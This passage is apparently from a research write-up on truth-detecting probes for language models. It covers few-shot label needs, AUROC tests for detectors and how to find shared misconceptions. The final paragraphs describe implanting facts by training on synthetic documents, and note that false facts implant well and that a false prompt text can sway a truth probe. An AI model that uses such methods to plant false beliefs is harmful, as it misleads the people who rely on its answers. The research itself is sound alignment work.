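If a model groups things much as people do, a few labels should be enough to show it which group a person means. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image models in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) and found a U-shaped relationship. Models whose representations were most like people's often learned well from few labels, but so did those whose representations were least like people's. The models in between did worse.

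This fits the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, whose conditions for learning from few labels don't require the network to resemble a person. Resemblance is plainly useful when the person's own judgement defines the concept, as with "funny". For questions of fact it has a drawback, because a model that groups things as people do may also share their misconceptions, which raises ρ. A model that makes unusual mistakes might need more labels, but the labeller would be more likely to notice its mistakes.

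### Finding and repairing misconceptions

The most informative labels are on cases where the model is known to err. To test an existing truth detector, a person could collect 20 answers that the model states confidently but a reliable source contradicts, and 20 confident answers that the source supports. An AUROC near 0.5 on these 40 answers would suggest that the detector can't separate the model's misconceptions from its correct answers. An AUROC well below 0.5 would suggest that it tends to score the false answers higher. With so few examples, the AUROC of a detector that scored answers at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so 0.45 is weak evidence that the detector favours false answers, while 0.25 is strong evidence.

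They can then add half of these cases to the training labels and test on the other half. An improvement would mean that the activations contained the distinction but the original labels were not enough to identify it.

If there is no improvement, the labels may not fit any direction. The training score won't show this, because it is usually perfect whatever the labels. Instead, the held-out score stays low as the number of labels grows from 50 to 100 to 200, as it did for lobster heads. The person should try other layers, as with the retinal vessels, and have someone else label a sample, because inconsistent labels also keep the held-out score low.

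Finding misconceptions that the model and the labeller share requires outside evidence, such as documents, measurements or the web searches behind Goodfire's labels. Checking every answer takes a lot of work, but the detector's scores can help a person choose where to start. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes had accepted by how close the less certain probe was to its threshold. With logistic probes, this ranking separated shared errors from true claims with an AUROC of 0.77 and needed no further labels. The person should also check some answers at random, because a firmly held misconception may score far from the threshold.

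When the activations lack the distinction, the person has to change them. The easiest way is to add the missing information to the prompt of the copy of the model that reads the answers. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this can work, since a convincing prompt was enough to change their truth probe's output. They also suggest that a false reference text would be just as effective, which makes the method risky.

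A lasting correction requires further training. Training on synthetic documents implanted false facts well, so it may also replace a false fact with a true one. Slocum and colleagues found that using a wide variety of documents mattered more than repeating the fact in different words. They also had to mix in ordinary web pages and put a marker before each synthetic document to keep the new fact from appearing in unrelated conversations. A correction that contradicts much of what the model represents will probably be harder to implant, as blatant falsehoods were. After training, the person should refit the detector on the new activations and test it on consequences of the corrected fact that were absent from the documents.
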